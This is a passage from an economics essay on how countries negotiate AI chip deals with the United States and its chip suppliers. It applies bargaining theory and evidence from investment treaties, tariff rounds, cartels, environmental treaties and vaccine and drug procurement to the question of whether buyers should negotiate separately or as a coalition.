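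- *After the first country has signed*, suppose the second refuses. The supplier can go on to the third, offer it 4 and still make 0.5. The second country would then be alone with 2, so it accepts 2 in the first place. The third, now alone, accepts 2 as well.
- *If the first country refuses*, the second can safely refuse too, because the supplier would have to pay the third 6 for a deal worth 4.5. Buying out the second for 6 and the third for 4 would cost 10, for deals worth 9. The supplier gives up and everybody keeps 6.

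The first country can therefore insist on 6, while the others get 2 each. The supplier pays 10 for deals worth 13.5. The countries' total falls from 18 to 10. Even counting the supplier's profit, the four parties together have less than if no one had signed.

The first country earns this premium only because the supplier can't get started without it. With deals worth 12, as in the original example, the supplier could profitably sign the other two even if the first refused. The first country would then be left alone with 2, so it too would have to accept 2. Signing early therefore helps a country only if its refusal would stop the whole process.

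Genicot and Ray's results are less stark when the supplier can return to an agent that has refused. Agents can then sometimes hold out for a while, but they eventually have to give in. *Contracts and Externalities* (Genicot and Ray 2003), an earlier version of the paper, also showed that the longest possible delay grows without limit as the parties become more patient. Even so, the agents never do as well as they would if they all stayed free.

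### When other countries' deals help

All of this reverses if an unsigned country benefits from its neighbours' deals, for instance by renting computing power from them. Its payoff might be 2 if all three countries are unsigned, 4 if two are, and 6 if it is the only one.

In separate negotiations, a country that expects the others to sign can get 6 by refusing, so the supplier has to offer it 6, or 18 in total for the three countries. If they negotiate jointly, a refusal leaves all of them without chips and with nobody to rent from, so their outside options are worth only 2 each. A supplier that makes the group a take-it-or-leave-it offer can then offer as little as 6 in total, two-thirds less than the countries would receive by negotiating separately.

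The take-it-or-leave-it assumption exaggerates the difference. If each negotiation splits its surplus evenly and takes the other countries' deals as given, the direction is the same but the gap halves:

| How the countries negotiate | Their total if others' deals hurt them (6, 4, 2) | Their total if others' deals help them (2, 4, 6) |
|---|---|---|
| Jointly, supplier makes the only offer | 18 | 6 |
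| Separately, supplier makes the only offer and each expects the others to sign | 6 | 18 |
| Jointly, even split | 27 | 21 |
| Separately, even split | 21 | 27 |

Separate bargaining can still leave some countries out in the second case. If each deal were worth 9 instead of 12, the supplier would make 27 − 18 = 9 by signing all three countries. It would make 18 − 8 = 10 by signing only two, because a country that refused would then be one of two unsigned countries and could expect only 4. The supplier would therefore stop at two, even though a third deal would add to the total.

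Segal proved a general version of both distortions. Under conditions that almost all the applications meet, a supplier tends to sign too many deals when the deals hurt non-signers, and too few when the deals help them.

### Which case fits chips

This depends largely on what a country wants the chips for. The second column of results better fits a country that mainly wants its companies to use AI. American rules let companies from most countries rent computing power abroad without a licence. A Kenyan bank can use a data centre in Abu Dhabi, and will probably pay less if there are competing ones in Qatar and Saudi Arabia.

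A country that wants to own chips, or to host data centres for others, is closer to the original example. The Gulf states are making similar offers of capital and cheap energy to the same American cloud companies, so a campus in one of them probably takes some business from the rest. Strict terms in one country may add to the harm by pushing smugglers into another, as seems to have happened in Southeast Asia.

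The rival supplier in the example is less realistic for now. China is the obvious candidate, and it loses a potential customer each time a government commits to American chips. But Chinese companies are seeking hundreds of thousands of American chips, so Chinese manufacturers probably can't yet make enough good ones for them, let alone for the Gulf.

Most allies are in neither position, because they can buy chips without a licence whatever Qatar signs. Segal showed that when the value a buyer gets from refusing doesn't depend on what others sign, a supplier that commits to public offers has no reason to distort them. One-by-one deals then produce as much total value as a joint negotiation would. This is one of the better arguments for bilateral bargaining, but it would no longer apply to allies if a licence were required worldwide.

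The Gulf allowances also don't show the worsening terms that divide-and-conquer offers would produce. Qatar got its chip deal last and received a larger allowance than its neighbours had in 2025, though it may also have given more in return. Overall, competition between hosts seems moderate, and access to rented computing weakens it for everyone else.

### Countries that can replace one another

The supplier has an outside option too. In *Worker Substitutability and Patterns of Unionisation*, Horn and Wolinsky (1988) analysed a firm that needs agreements with two groups of workers, who decide beforehand whether to form one union or two. They found that the groups form one union if they are substitutes, meaning that one can do much of the other's work, and two if they are complements, meaning that the firm needs both together.

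Suppose the firm earns 10 with both groups of workers and nothing without them, and the workers have no other income. A joint union that splits the surplus evenly with the firm gets 5. If the groups bargain separately, each gets half of what it adds to the firm's earnings with the other group. If the firm could earn 8 with either group alone, each adds 2 and gets 1, for a total of 2. If it could earn only 4 with either group alone, each adds 6 and gets 3, for a total of 6, which is more than the joint union gets.

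In chip deals, a country's contribution is what it offers Washington. Several Gulf states can provide capital, electricity and land, so if one refuses, Washington can get much of the same from another. These states are close to substitutes and would probably gain by bargaining together. Countries that control different machines that every advanced chip factory needs are closer to complements. Each can threaten to hold up the whole supply chain on its own, so it would lose some bargaining power by uniting with another.

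The two effects can conflict. Three neighbouring countries might be interchangeable as hosts, which favours a coalition, but also able to rent computing from one another, which favours separate talks. A coalition of hosts also gains less when the supplier has plenty of other customers. If Nvidia can sell every chip it makes, losing the whole Gulf may barely reduce its sales, although Washington would still lose the investment.

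### Whom the supplier approaches first

Suppliers often choose the order of their negotiations, and the best order depends on how the deals affect one another. Münster and Reisinger modelled a supplier and two buyers who differ only in bargaining strength, defined as the probability that the buyer makes the offer. They mainly considered effects on a buyer that signs, such as losing sales when a rival signs too.

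The total surplus is highest if the supplier negotiates with the stronger buyer first, whether the deals help or hurt one another. The supplier and the first buyer don't fully take into account how their deal affects the second one, because the second buyer will keep part of the gains from the second deal. They take more of that effect into account if the second buyer is weak and will leave most of those gains to the supplier.

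When deals hurt each other, starting with the stronger buyer also suits the supplier. The first buyer will want compensation for the harm it expects from the second deal, and the supplier has to include that in any offer it makes. But a strong buyer usually makes the offer itself, and only needs to leave the supplier what the supplier could earn from the second buyer alone, which doesn't depend on the harm. When deals help each other, the supplier often prefers to start with the weaker buyer, even though the total is smaller. This fits the common advice to negotiators to get the easy parties on board first.

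Washington began with some of the richest buyers, as Münster and Reisinger's model would predict for rival hosts. Those buyers also most needed licences and could offer the most in return, so we can infer little about American strategy from the order alone. In the model, negotiating with all the buyers at once would have been worse for the supplier if each deal reduced the value of the others, but might have been better if each deal increased it.

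Iaryczower and Oliveros (2022), in *Collective Hold-Up*, found that buyers negotiating one by one can do worse when each of them bargains harder, if the supplier needs a minimum number of them as partners before anyone benefits. Tough partners who sign late can extract a lot, because the project is nearly complete and the supplier badly wants to finish it. The supplier expects this, so it won't pay early signatories much, and each partner would rather wait. If the project is valuable enough to the supplier, the partners lose more from the delay than they gain from being tough, and they would be better off giving up much of their bargaining power.

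Chip sales mostly do not fit that description, because a deal with Qatar is useful to Washington even if no one else signs. An international scheme for tracking chips might fit it, because the scheme needs many participants to work. A supplier with the power to set terms could get agreement on such a scheme faster than a series of hard bargains would, and even the buyers might prefer that.

### The early buyer's worry

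A country that signs early also risks the supplier later giving its rivals a better deal. McAfee and Schwartz (1994), in *Opportunism in Multilateral Vertical Contracting*, studied this problem for a manufacturer that supplies competing firms.

In Segal's version, two firms buy a good from one supplier and resell it in the same market, where the price is $100 minus the number of units they sell combined. All other costs are zero. Together, the firms earn the most by selling 50 units at $50 each. Suppose each firm buys 25 units, and the first pays the supplier the full $1,250 it expects to earn.

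The supplier and the second firm now have no reason to care about the first firm's revenue. Together they do best if the second firm sells 37.5 units instead of 25. The market price then falls to $37.50, the second firm's revenue rises to about $1,406, and the first firm's revenue falls by more than $300, to about $938. A buyer that foresees this will pay less at the outset, so the supplier's freedom to make later deals hurts the supplier. Segal proved that in his model a supplier can never do better with private offers than by publicly committing to all its contracts.

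A Gulf state that spends billions on data centres for regional customers faces a similar risk if Washington later allows a neighbour to build larger ones. The obvious remedy is a most-favoured-nation clause, which would entitle the first state to any better terms Washington later gives another country. The governments have not published their agreements, so it is not publicly known whether any Gulf deal contains such a clause.

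Such a clause works best when "better terms" means a lower price. DeGraba (1996), in *Most‐Favored‐Customer Clauses and Multilateral Contracting*, cites an earlier finding that the clause can solve the commitment problem for the seller of a durable good. But McAfee and Schwartz found that nondiscrimination clauses generally fail when contracts are more complicated, even if the buyers are identical. For example, each firm might pay a fixed fee plus a price per unit, and the supplier might then offer one firm's rival a lower unit price in return for a higher fee. The clause lets the firm switch to the same contract, but the higher fee may no longer be worth paying once the rival's cheaper supplies have pushed down the market price.

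Chip deals are more complicated still. If a later country gets twice as many chips but promises three times the investment and accepts stricter inspections, an early signatory can't easily show that those terms are better. A clause limited to chip numbers would be easier to enforce, although Washington could avoid it by allowing the later country faster chips. McAfee and Schwartz suggest that buyers' distrust may explain why so many franchisers give everyone the same contract and rarely change it. The same reasoning supports a published common rule for chips, and that argument should appeal to the supplier.

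The clause also doesn't help the countries hurt most by divide-and-conquer offers. In the 6, 4, 2 sequence the terms get worse over time, so the first country has no better terms to claim later. The second and third would need a right to the best terms the supplier has *already* given, which would raise the total it gives from 12 to 18.

*Private contracting with externalities* (Miklós-Thal and Shaffer, 2017) found that these offers can arise when they are public but not when they are private, if a buyer who receives an unexpected offer assumes that the others' offers have not changed. In the example, the supplier could secretly cut the first country's offer from 6 to 2, and the country would accept because it still expected the others to sign. A generous first offer made in private is therefore never credible. But Gulf governments have announced their deals while keeping the terms secret.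 A neighbour can see that another country has signed, and that alone may put enough pressure on it to sign too.

### Evidence from investment treaties

Bilateral investment treaties are one of the closest historical parallels. A government that signs one promises to protect the other country's investors, typically by compensating them if it expropriates their investments and by accepting international arbitration of disputes.

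In *Why LDCs Sign Treaties That Hurt Them*, Guzman (1998) asks why developing countries acted together at the United Nations to reject the Hull Rule, then individually signed treaties that gave investors at least as much protection. The Hull Rule was an American doctrine that a state must pay "prompt, adequate and effective" compensation for property it takes. Guzman argues that the countries were better placed to resist as a group, because each one alone could draw investment away from its competitors by offering stronger guarantees. Once they all did so, most of the advantage disappeared, but they were still bound by the guarantees.

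Guzman's argument is based on incentives and does not measure losses. It also includes a point in favour of bilateral deals. Investors may avoid a country that could seize a factory once it is built, and a treaty lets the government make a promise they can believe. Guzman accepts that the treaties may have made the world as a whole more efficient, even if developing countries as a group lost. A chip agreement could similarly let an honest buyer prove that it will not resell, making possible a sale that would otherwise be too risky.

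In *Competing for Capital*, Elkins, Guzman and Simmons (2006) tested whether competition drove the treaties' spread between 1960 and 2000. They found that countries were more likely to sign after their economic competitors had signed, identifying competitors by features such as similar exports. They also found some evidence that coercion and learning played a part, and less evidence that governments were simply copying culturally similar countries.

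The result supports the first half of Guzman's argument, that one country's signature puts pressure on others. It doesn't establish the second half, that the signatories ended up worse off, and Elkins and colleagues took no position on whether the competition was good for development. The parallel with chips is also imperfect. Investors came from many rich countries, while Washington controls access to nearly all the leading chips, so buyers under similar pressure to sign would have fewer alternatives than the developing countries did.

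### Evidence from tariffs

Trade negotiations provide better numbers, including a test of the most-favoured-nation principle. Under this principle, a member of the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), the predecessor of the World Trade Organization, that cuts a tariff for one member normally has to cut it for all. Pairs of countries can still negotiate, but their deals affect everyone else. *Multilateral Tariff Bargaining* (Staiger, 2018) shows with three countries that a single tariff for all foreign suppliers leads to a single world price, and that each country's tariff affects the welfare of the other two through that price.

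Bagwell, Staiger and Yurukoglu (2021), in *Quantitative Analysis of Multiparty Tariff Negotiations*, estimated what difference the principle made in the Uruguay Round, the GATT negotiations of 1986 to 1994. They built a model of world trade from 1990 data, with six major economies, five regions for the rest of the world, and 67 sectors. They then added bargaining in which each pair of countries strikes a Nash bargain while taking the other pairs' results as given, an approach that goes back to Horn and Wolinsky. In the model, seven pairs negotiated over 151 tariffs, which covered 55 per cent of world trade in industrial goods.

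The researchers chose the bargaining weights that best reproduced the tariff cuts between 1990 and 2000. Then they removed the most-favoured-nation requirement, so that each country could charge different tariffs to different partners, and recalculated the outcome.

| Outcome | Change in world real income from 1990 |
|---|---|
| Best possible levels for the tariffs under negotiation | +0.34% |
| Uruguay Round with the most-favoured-nation rule | About one-fifth of that gain, or +0.07% |
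| Uruguay Round without it | −0.02% |

Under the rule, every member benefited from a tariff cut that two others had negotiated, so countries had a reason to let others make the concessions. This free-riding helps explain why the negotiators achieved only a fifth of the possible gain. Without the rule, they would have cut tariffs further on average, as supporters of bilateral deals would expect.

But those deeper cuts would have hurt other countries. A lower American tariff for Japan alone would draw sales away from South Korea, and neither Washington nor Tokyo would have to consider that loss. Together, the bilateral deals would have cut some tariffs too far and distorted trade in favour of the countries that signed them, enough to wipe out the whole gain. This is the same mechanism as Segal's, in which parties make too many deals when those deals hurt outsiders.

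Most-favoured-nation treatment made agreements help outsiders they would otherwise have hurt, though it allowed some free-riding. It also made bargaining power matter less. Bagwell and colleagues found that the strongest countries would have gained most from abandoning the rule, and the weakest would have lost most.

The ranking of countries may be unreliable. The estimates give the United States almost no bargaining weight against the European Union, Japan or South Korea, which seems inconsistent with its influence in trade talks, and several of the estimates are very imprecise. The model also assumes that governments maximise national income, and it leaves out agriculture and everything else on the Uruguay Round's agenda. Its predicted tariff changes had a correlation of only 0.38 with the actual ones. The estimated loss of 0.02 per cent is so small that how the result compares with the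 most-favoured-nation outcome matters more than the fact that it is a loss.

The result also needs care when applied to chips because, in the Uruguay Round, both sides of each pair had a market to open, and a tariff cut could be extended to every member at once. Washington can't promise every country the chips it offered Qatar if factories can't make enough, and it may have good security reasons to treat some buyers differently. It could more easily extend the same conditions to everyone, such as the same security standards and limits on what it may ask in return.

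Bagwell and colleagues also tested how abandoning the rule would look to each pair of countries if it considered only its own deal. Each pair looked clearly better off. The losses appeared only when all the pairs abandoned the rule, so a government could judge each bilateral deal correctly by itself and still end up worse off.

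## What makes a buyers' coalition hold or break

A buyers' coalition protects its members only as long as none of them signs a separate deal with the supplier. The supplier has reason to offer one member generous terms, because once that member signs, the others can be won over with smaller concessions. The coalition's survival therefore depends largely on how much a member would lose by leaving. Even a coalition that holds will achieve little if the supplier can easily sell to other buyers.

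### The price of one defection

In the example of exclusive chip contracts, each deal is worth 12. An unsigned country can expect 6 if three countries remain unsigned, 4 if two do, and 2 if it is the only one left. If countries A, B and C negotiate jointly, they can get 6 each, or 18 in total.

Suppose the supplier offers A a better deal to sign alone. If the coalition then collapses, B accepts 4 and C accepts 2, so the supplier gives those two 6 instead of 12. It could then give A as much as 12 without exceeding the original total of 18. It would probably start much lower, since an offer of 7 already beats A's share of 6 and reduces the supplier's total to 13.

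A penalty for leaving has to be at least as large as the member's gain from the highest offer the supplier can afford, because the supplier will raise its offer if a low one fails. A gets 6 by staying and at most 12 by leaving, so a penalty of 6 is enough. If B and C stay together after A leaves, they can still hold out for 4 each. The supplier can then offer A at most 18 − 8 = 10, which is 4 more than A gets by staying, so a penalty of 4 is enough.

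These penalties equal the damage A does to B and C, who lose 2 and 4 if they split up, or 2 each if they stay together. A coalition could therefore require any departing member to compensate the others, without guessing what the supplier might offer. The members would still have to agree how to measure the loss, which is hard when it depends on whether a rival supplier would have appeared.

### Internal and external stability

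The usual test of whether a coalition will last comes from d'Aspremont, Jacquemin and colleagues (1983), in *On the stability of collusive price leadership*, who studied a cartel of sellers. Some of the firms in an industry form a cartel and set a price, and the rest take that price as given. Let M(k) be what each member earns when the cartel has k members, and O(k) what each outsider earns. The cartel is

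- *internally stable* if no member gains by leaving: O(k − 1) ≤ M(k);
- *externally stable* if no outsider gains by joining: M(k + 1) ≤ O(k).

Cartel members hold back production to keep the price up. Outsiders can sell as much as they like at the higher price, so an outsider always earns more than a member. The economist George Stigler observed in 1950 that the promoter of a merger can expect "almost every encouragement, in fact, except participation" from other firms.

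But a firm that leaves also pushes the price down, and it may lose more from this than it gains from selling freely. D'Aspremont and colleagues proved that with a finite number of identical firms, some stable cartel always exists. Their proof starts with a single firm and adds others one at a time, as long as the next one gains by joining. Each newcomer gained by joining, so it has no reason to leave, and the process stops when no other firm wants to join. If there were infinitely many tiny firms, one departure would not affect the price, and every cartel would fall apart.

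The stable cartel may be very small. In the paper's worked example it has three members in any industry with at least four firms.

Barrett (1994), in *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements*, applied the same test to treaties, which no outside authority can enforce, and concluded that they achieve little when many countries share a resource. The UN agency FAO works through one version of the model. Each of N countries decides how much pollution to cut. It gains w from every unit that any country cuts, and cutting q units itself costs it cq²/2. On its own, a country cuts w/c. A member of a coalition of k countries takes the benefits to all k into account, so it cuts k times as much. When these amounts go into the formula for internal stability, w, c and N all cancel out, leaving

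(k − 1)(k − 3) ≤ 0.

No coalition of more than three countries is stable, whether ten countries share the problem or two hundred. FAO's figures for ten countries show why:

| Members | Each member gets | Each outsider gets | All ten together |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 3,800 | 38,000 |
| 2 | 4,000 | 4,600 | 44,800 |
| 3 | 4,600 | 6,200 | 57,200 |
| 4 | 5,600 | 8,600 | 74,000 |
| 9 | 16,600 | 32,600 | 182,000 |
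| 10 | 20,000 | – | 200,000 |

When two countries have an agreement, a third country's payoff is 4,600 whether or not it joins. A fourth country's payoff would fall from 6,200 to 5,600 if it joined, so it stays out. The three members achieve only about 12 per cent of the gain from full cooperation. Larger agreements fail because a country that leaves saves a lot, while the remaining members respond by cutting only a little less.

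Under other assumptions about costs and benefits, a stable agreement can include any number of countries, from none to all. But in Barrett's analysis, many countries sign only if full cooperation would be barely better than each country acting alone.

Buyers of AI chips differ from polluters in two ways. Only a few countries want chips by the hundred thousand and need a licence to get them, so each departure would noticeably weaken the remaining coalition, which helps stability. But a chip supplier can reward a member for leaving, which nobody does in these models. The payoff from leaving, O(k − 1), therefore depends partly on the supplier, whose offer may break a coalition that would otherwise hold.

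The outcome also depends on what the remaining members do after one leaves. *Cooperation, Stability and Self-Enforcement in International Environmental Agreements* (Chander and Tulkens, 2006) discusses two competing concepts of stability. In Barrett's version, the remaining members carry on together, while in the other they dissolve the coalition and each acts alone. A believable threat to dissolve would hold all ten polluters together, because a country that left would fall from 20,000 to 3,800 instead of rising to 32,600. The same threat backfires for the chip buyers, because B and C would cost the supplier less if they split up, and it could then offer A 12 instead of 10. A buyers' coalition should therefore promise to carry on without a defector.

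### Ways to keep members in

A penalty for signing a separate deal works only if someone can enforce it. FAO points out that no one can force a country to defend itself before the International Court of Justice, or to accept a punishment if it loses. Members could instead deposit money with a third party in advance and forfeit it if they sign separately. The deposits would have to be large, because the data centres at stake are worth tens of billions.

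Coalition members would also have to notice a breach. McEvoy and Stranlund (2006), in *Enforcing 'Self-Enforcing' International Environmental Agreements*, object that the term "self-enforcing" describes whether countries stay in an agreement, not whether they comply with it. A chip buyer could formally remain a member while privately settling its own terms with Washington. The Saudi package of November 2025 combined chips with fighter aircraft and nuclear cooperation, so Washington could easily reward a defector with something other than chips. To detect such deals, members would probably have to disclose their wider dealings with Washington, which few governments would like.

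Payments between members are of limited help in holding a coalition together. B and C would give up as much as 6 to keep A, which is the most the supplier can add to A's share. But the supplier can approach B or C instead. To protect all three against an offer of 12, the coalition would have to give each member 12, or 36 in total, and it has only 18. Payments work better if the members differ and everyone knows which one is most tempted to leave, such as a state that urgently needs chips but is short of cash.

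A deadline can make a buyers' coalition easier to join, because a government may agree to avoid separate talks for six months when it would never agree to do so indefinitely. But the supplier then knows how long to wait. Waiting usually favours the supplier, because chip buyers lose computing time with every month of delay while Nvidia can sell to others.

The European Union used timing better when it bought COVID-19 vaccines in 2020. Its member states promised not to negotiate separately with a manufacturer for a vaccine that the European Commission was buying on their behalf. If a joint contract obliged a government to buy doses, it had five working days to opt out, and it could open its own talks with that manufacturer only after the Commission had signed. The group's contract came first, so no manufacturer could use a generous early deal with one country to pressure the rest. The promise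 still came under strain. In January 2021, when doses were short, the EU's health commissioner reminded ministers that they had all agreed to it, according to Agence Europe's *Stella Kyriakides reminds Member States of their commitments under EU Vaccine Strategy*.

Members can also discourage each other from leaving by linking chips to something else they value. The six members of the Gulf Cooperation Council, including Saudi Arabia, Qatar and the UAE, already have a group-purchasing programme for medicines (Dubois, Lefouili and Straub, 2020, *Pooled Procurement of Drugs in Low and Middle Income Countries*). A state that signed its own chip deal could lose its place in such a programme. But the threat works only if the others would carry it out, and cheaper medicines are worth little compared with a national AI industry. Saudi Arabia and the UAE also broke off relations with Qatar from 2017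 to 2021, which makes the three unlikely partners in an agreement that depends on trust.

A buyers' coalition can discourage countries from staying outside and enjoying its benefits for free by reserving some benefits for members. For example, if members built a shared data centre and rented its computing power at cost only to one another, outsiders would have a reason to join and members would have a reason to stay.

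### When a larger buyer pays less

Even a coalition that holds may not get a better price. Chipty and Snyder (1999) showed in *The Role of Firm Size in Bilateral Bargaining* that merging strengthens buyers' bargaining position if each additional unit sold adds less to the supplier's surplus than the one before, and weakens it if each unit adds more.

A buyer bargains over what its own purchase adds when everyone else has already bought. *Do Buyer-Size Discounts Depend on the Curvature of the Surplus Function?* (Normann, Ruffle and Snyder, 2003) tested this in an experiment with 72 participants. A seller could make four units. Two small buyers wanted one unit each and a large buyer wanted two, and every unit was worth 100 to its buyer. In one version, the four units cost the seller 0, 5, 15 and 60 to make. A small buyer's unit is then effectively the fourth, so the seller will not accept less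 than 60 for it. The large buyer's units are effectively the third and fourth, which cost 75 together, so the seller will accept 37.5 each.

In this version, large buyers bid 12 per cent less per unit on average, and 14 per cent less among the bids that sellers accepted. When the seller's costs per unit were constant or falling, large and small buyers bid practically the same. The experiment supports the theory about when discounts appear, but the theory predicted a much larger discount of 37.5 per cent.

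When a chip company is working at full capacity, serving one customer costs it the sale it could have made to another. Suppose three countries each want one batch of chips, and American companies would pay 30 for the first available batch, 28 for the second and 26 for the third. If one country refuses to buy alone, the supplier can sell that batch for 30, so the country can't push its price below that. If all three refuse together, the supplier would get only 84 for the three batches, so the coalition could push the average price down to 28.

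If American demand were so large that companies would pay 30 for every batch, the supplier would lose nothing even if all three countries walked away, and the coalition would gain nothing from its size. Scarcity alone leaves buyers some advantage from size, but scarcity combined with many other customers willing to pay nearly the same price removes it.

The queue for advanced chips is mostly American. Customers with billing addresses outside the United States provided 53 per cent of Nvidia's revenue in the year to January 2025, but this overstates foreign demand. Singapore accounted for 18 per cent of revenue but less than 2 per cent of shipments, because companies used it to centralise invoices. Buyers outside the United States therefore probably account for less than half of purchases, and the members of any plausible coalition for much less.

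The Gulf states also have less demand to withhold than their deals imply, because most of the Emirati and Qatari chips are reportedly meant for American companies, which could order them for Texas instead.

Losing Gulf investment and foreign governments' cooperation on export controls would hurt the US government more than losing their orders would hurt Nvidia. A coalition therefore has a better chance of limiting US demands than of lowering Nvidia's prices.

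A coalition might seek better terms from other chip makers, but its size can be a handicap. *Buyer Power and Mutual Dependency in a Model of Negotiations* (Inderst and Montez, 2019) found that a larger buyer pays less per unit if there is only one seller. With several sellers, each finds a large buyer hard to replace, but the buyer also finds each seller hard to replace because the others would struggle to fill such a big order. If buyers have little bargaining power, the larger one then pays more per unit. A country that needs 5,000 chips might get them from one of Nvidia's smaller competitors, but a coalition that needs 500,000 a year probably could not.

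Studies of actual prices also suggest that the ability to switch matters more than size. Ellison and Snyder (2010), in *Countervailing Power in Wholesale Pharmaceuticals*, compared what American drugstores paid for antibiotics in the early 1990s. Large chains paid no less than independent shops for patented antibiotics, which a pharmacist must supply if a doctor has prescribed them. The chains saved at most 2 per cent on antibiotics whose patents had expired. Hospitals got substantial discounts, which Ellison and Snyder attribute to hospitals' lists of approved drugs. A hospital can leave a drug off its list and have its doctors prescribe a similar one, so manufacturers must compete for a place.

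A coalition of governments could copy the hospitals by promising all its orders to whichever chip designer offered the best terms. That might lower Nvidia's price by giving AMD a chance to win the orders, but it would not weaken Washington's position, because both companies are American and their chips need the same licences.

Television is a partial exception. Doudchenko and Yurukoglu (2016), in *Size Effects and Bargaining Power in the Multichannel Television Industry*, estimated that large American distributors such as Comcast pay about 25 per cent less for content than small ones. Chipty and Snyder's own estimates, based on cable channels' advertising revenue, had suggested the opposite, so the evidence is mixed even within this industry. Size might still matter more in television because a channel that loses Comcast can't replace those viewers by selling to another distributor, whereas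 Nvidia can sell a rejected chip to the next customer.

### Pooled buying of medicines

Dubois and colleagues studied 40 medicines in seven low- and middle-income countries from 2015 to 2017. In three of the countries, some public bodies bought a drug through a central agency while others bought the same drug themselves, so the researchers could compare prices. Drugs bought centrally were 33 per cent cheaper. The difference fell to 15 per cent after the researchers corrected for the possibility that governments centralise the purchases on which they expect to save the most.

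The saving depended on competition among the manufacturers. The researchers measured concentration by adding up the squares of the suppliers' market shares, which gives 100 per cent for a monopoly and 50 per cent for two equal firms. In the corrected estimates, the advantage of central buying disappeared at 46 per cent. This threshold is uncertain, since it was 87 per cent before the correction. But a company with 70 per cent of a market brings the index to 49 per cent alone, so the market for AI chips, which Nvidia dominates, is probably above 46 per cent. The market for American export licences has only one supplier, so its index is 100 per cent, which is above both thresholds.

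These figures are for pooling within a country, and pooling between countries seems to work differently. *Procurement Institutions and Essential Drug Supply in Low and Middle-Income Countries* (Wang and Zahur, 2024) examines purchases of antibiotics and of drugs for HIV, malaria and tuberculosis in 106 countries from 2007 to 2017. International pooling reduced prices most for small buyers and for drugs with few suppliers, while pooling within a country worked best for large buyers and for drugs with many suppliers.

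This is the most encouraging result for a coalition of small countries that want AI chips, but it may be partly due to the buying power of the Global Fund. The Fund, which is financed by donors, runs one of the main pooling schemes and is the largest funder of programmes against HIV, tuberculosis and malaria. A manufacturer that turns it down loses a large part of the world market. A group of small chip buyers would not make up such a large share of their market, and chip makers, unlike makers of malaria tablets, have richer customers waiting to buy the same product.

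Pooled orders through the Global Fund's scheme were also less likely to arrive late, but countries often had to place them earlier. This trade-off suits a hospital with predictable needs better than a government that wants the newest chip as soon as it comes out.

### COVAX and the rich countries' own contracts

COVAX was an attempt to buy vaccines for the whole world during a shortage. Gavi, an international vaccine alliance, ran the purchasing scheme, which 193 countries and territories joined in 2020. Donors paid for the poorer participants, while richer ones paid for themselves and could still buy elsewhere.

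They did so on a scale that the designers had not expected, according to an independent evaluation by Cooper, Jain and colleagues (2023), in *COVAX Facility and AMC Formative Review and Baseline Study*. By the end of 2021, COVAX had distributed just under 1 billion doses, compared with a target of 2 billion. Its importance varied enormously with income:

| Participants | COVAX's share of their vaccine supplies in 2021 |
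|---|---|
| Low-income countries | 79% |
| Donor-supported lower-middle-income countries, except India | 38% |
| Donor-supported upper-middle-income countries | 37% |
| Self-financing upper-middle-income countries | 2% |
| Self-financing high-income countries | 1.3% |

The donor-supported countries received 833 million doses, close to the 950 million planned for them, but most arrived late in 2021. At the end of that year, only 8.5 per cent of people in low-income countries had received a dose, compared with more than three-quarters in high-income countries.

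COVAX obtained the lowest prices on the market for poorer countries, but it could not obtain an early place in the queue, which mattered more. Cooper and colleagues blame the market power of rich countries, along with hoarding and export bans. India's export ban was the worst because it cut off COVAX's main supplier for poorer countries. COVAX also had little cash at first, though the evaluators could not establish whether that delayed its deals.

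Chip buyers could face the same problem. When production is limited, each bilateral contract pushes other buyers back in the queue. A coalition that negotiates only over price may therefore miss terms worth more than a discount, such as delivery dates and protection against losing its place in the queue.

COVAX is weaker evidence on whether coalitions can hold, because it never asked its members not to sign their own deals. In that sense it was a joint purchasing service rather than a buyers' coalition. A summary of the later evaluation, published by Gavi, concludes that any such scheme must be able to work while high-income countries meet their needs elsewhere. A chip coalition would likewise have to plan for American companies and the richest governments to keep buying outside it.

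The vaccine shortage was also temporary. By 2022 COVAX had too many doses and was renegotiating its orders to avoid waste, according to RTI International's *Evaluation of COVAX Facility and AMC and COVAX Pillar Delivery Efforts* (2025). Chip buyers can't count on a glut to restore their leverage, because a population needs only so many vaccinations, but there is no comparable limit on how much computing power companies may want.

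### Joint purchasing in the European Union

The EU's vaccine scheme came much closer to being a buyers' coalition, because its members had promised not to negotiate separately. By November 2021 the Commission had signed 11 contracts with eight manufacturers for up to 4.6 billion doses, at a cost of €71 billion, according to the European Court of Auditors' *EU COVID-19 vaccine procurement* (2022).

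The EU's vaccine-buying coalition took time to form. Britain set up its vaccine taskforce on 17 April 2020, and the EU's steering board followed nine weeks later. Meanwhile, Germany, France, Italy and the Netherlands had formed an alliance and announced a deal with AstraZeneca for up to 400 million doses. The Commission took over that deal and extended it to all 27 members. The large countries could probably have secured vaccines on their own, so the small members benefited more from the decision to share the deal.

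The EU paid an average of about €15 per vaccine dose, while Britain, with less than a sixth of the EU's population, paid around £10, or roughly €12. This comparison doesn't support the idea that larger buyers pay less, but it also doesn't show that the EU negotiated badly, because the two bought different mixes of vaccines over different periods.

The difference in contract terms was more damaging. Britain had obtained some form of priority delivery in four of its five vaccine contracts, while none of the EU's eight advance purchase agreements explicitly gave it priority if demand exceeded supply. AstraZeneca delivered only 30 million of the 120 million doses it owed the EU in the first quarter of 2021. A Brussels court found that the company had intentionally breached its contract by not using two of its production sites for the EU, which gave Britain priority. The court ordered it to deliver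 50 million doses by late September or pay €10 per missing dose. In the first half of the year, the EU vaccinated its population more slowly than Britain and the United States did.

The coalition nevertheless held, and by the end of 2021 it had received nearly 952 million doses and fully vaccinated 80 per cent of adults. Its terms also improved, with four of the later contracts including discounts for late delivery and two signed in 2021 giving the EU priority from 2022, with penalties. The coalition had not grown, so its size can't explain the improvement. Vaccines had become less scarce and the negotiators had learned from their early mistakes, but the auditors' evidence does not separate the effects of these two causes.

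A group of chip buyers could copy the EU members' promise not to negotiate separately for vaccines, but it would lack much of what supported that promise. The EU already had common courts, a joint budget and officials who could negotiate for everyone. It also had vaccine factories on its territory, and in January 2021 it gave itself the power to block exports, a power it used once. The Gulf states make no advanced chips that they could withhold in return.

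The EU's later scheme for gas was much looser. After Russia cut its deliveries in 2022, the EU required companies to register part of their demand on a common platform, but not to buy anything. The required amount was 15 per cent of what their countries needed to fill their gas storage. In the first round, in May 2023, companies asked for 11.6 billion cubic metres, suppliers offered 13.4 billion, and the platform matched 10.9 billion. Buyers and sellers then negotiated their contracts privately, so the matched volume doesn't show how much gas changed hands or at what price. European gas prices had already fallen to around a tenth of their 2022 peak, which makes any effect of the platform even harder to detect.

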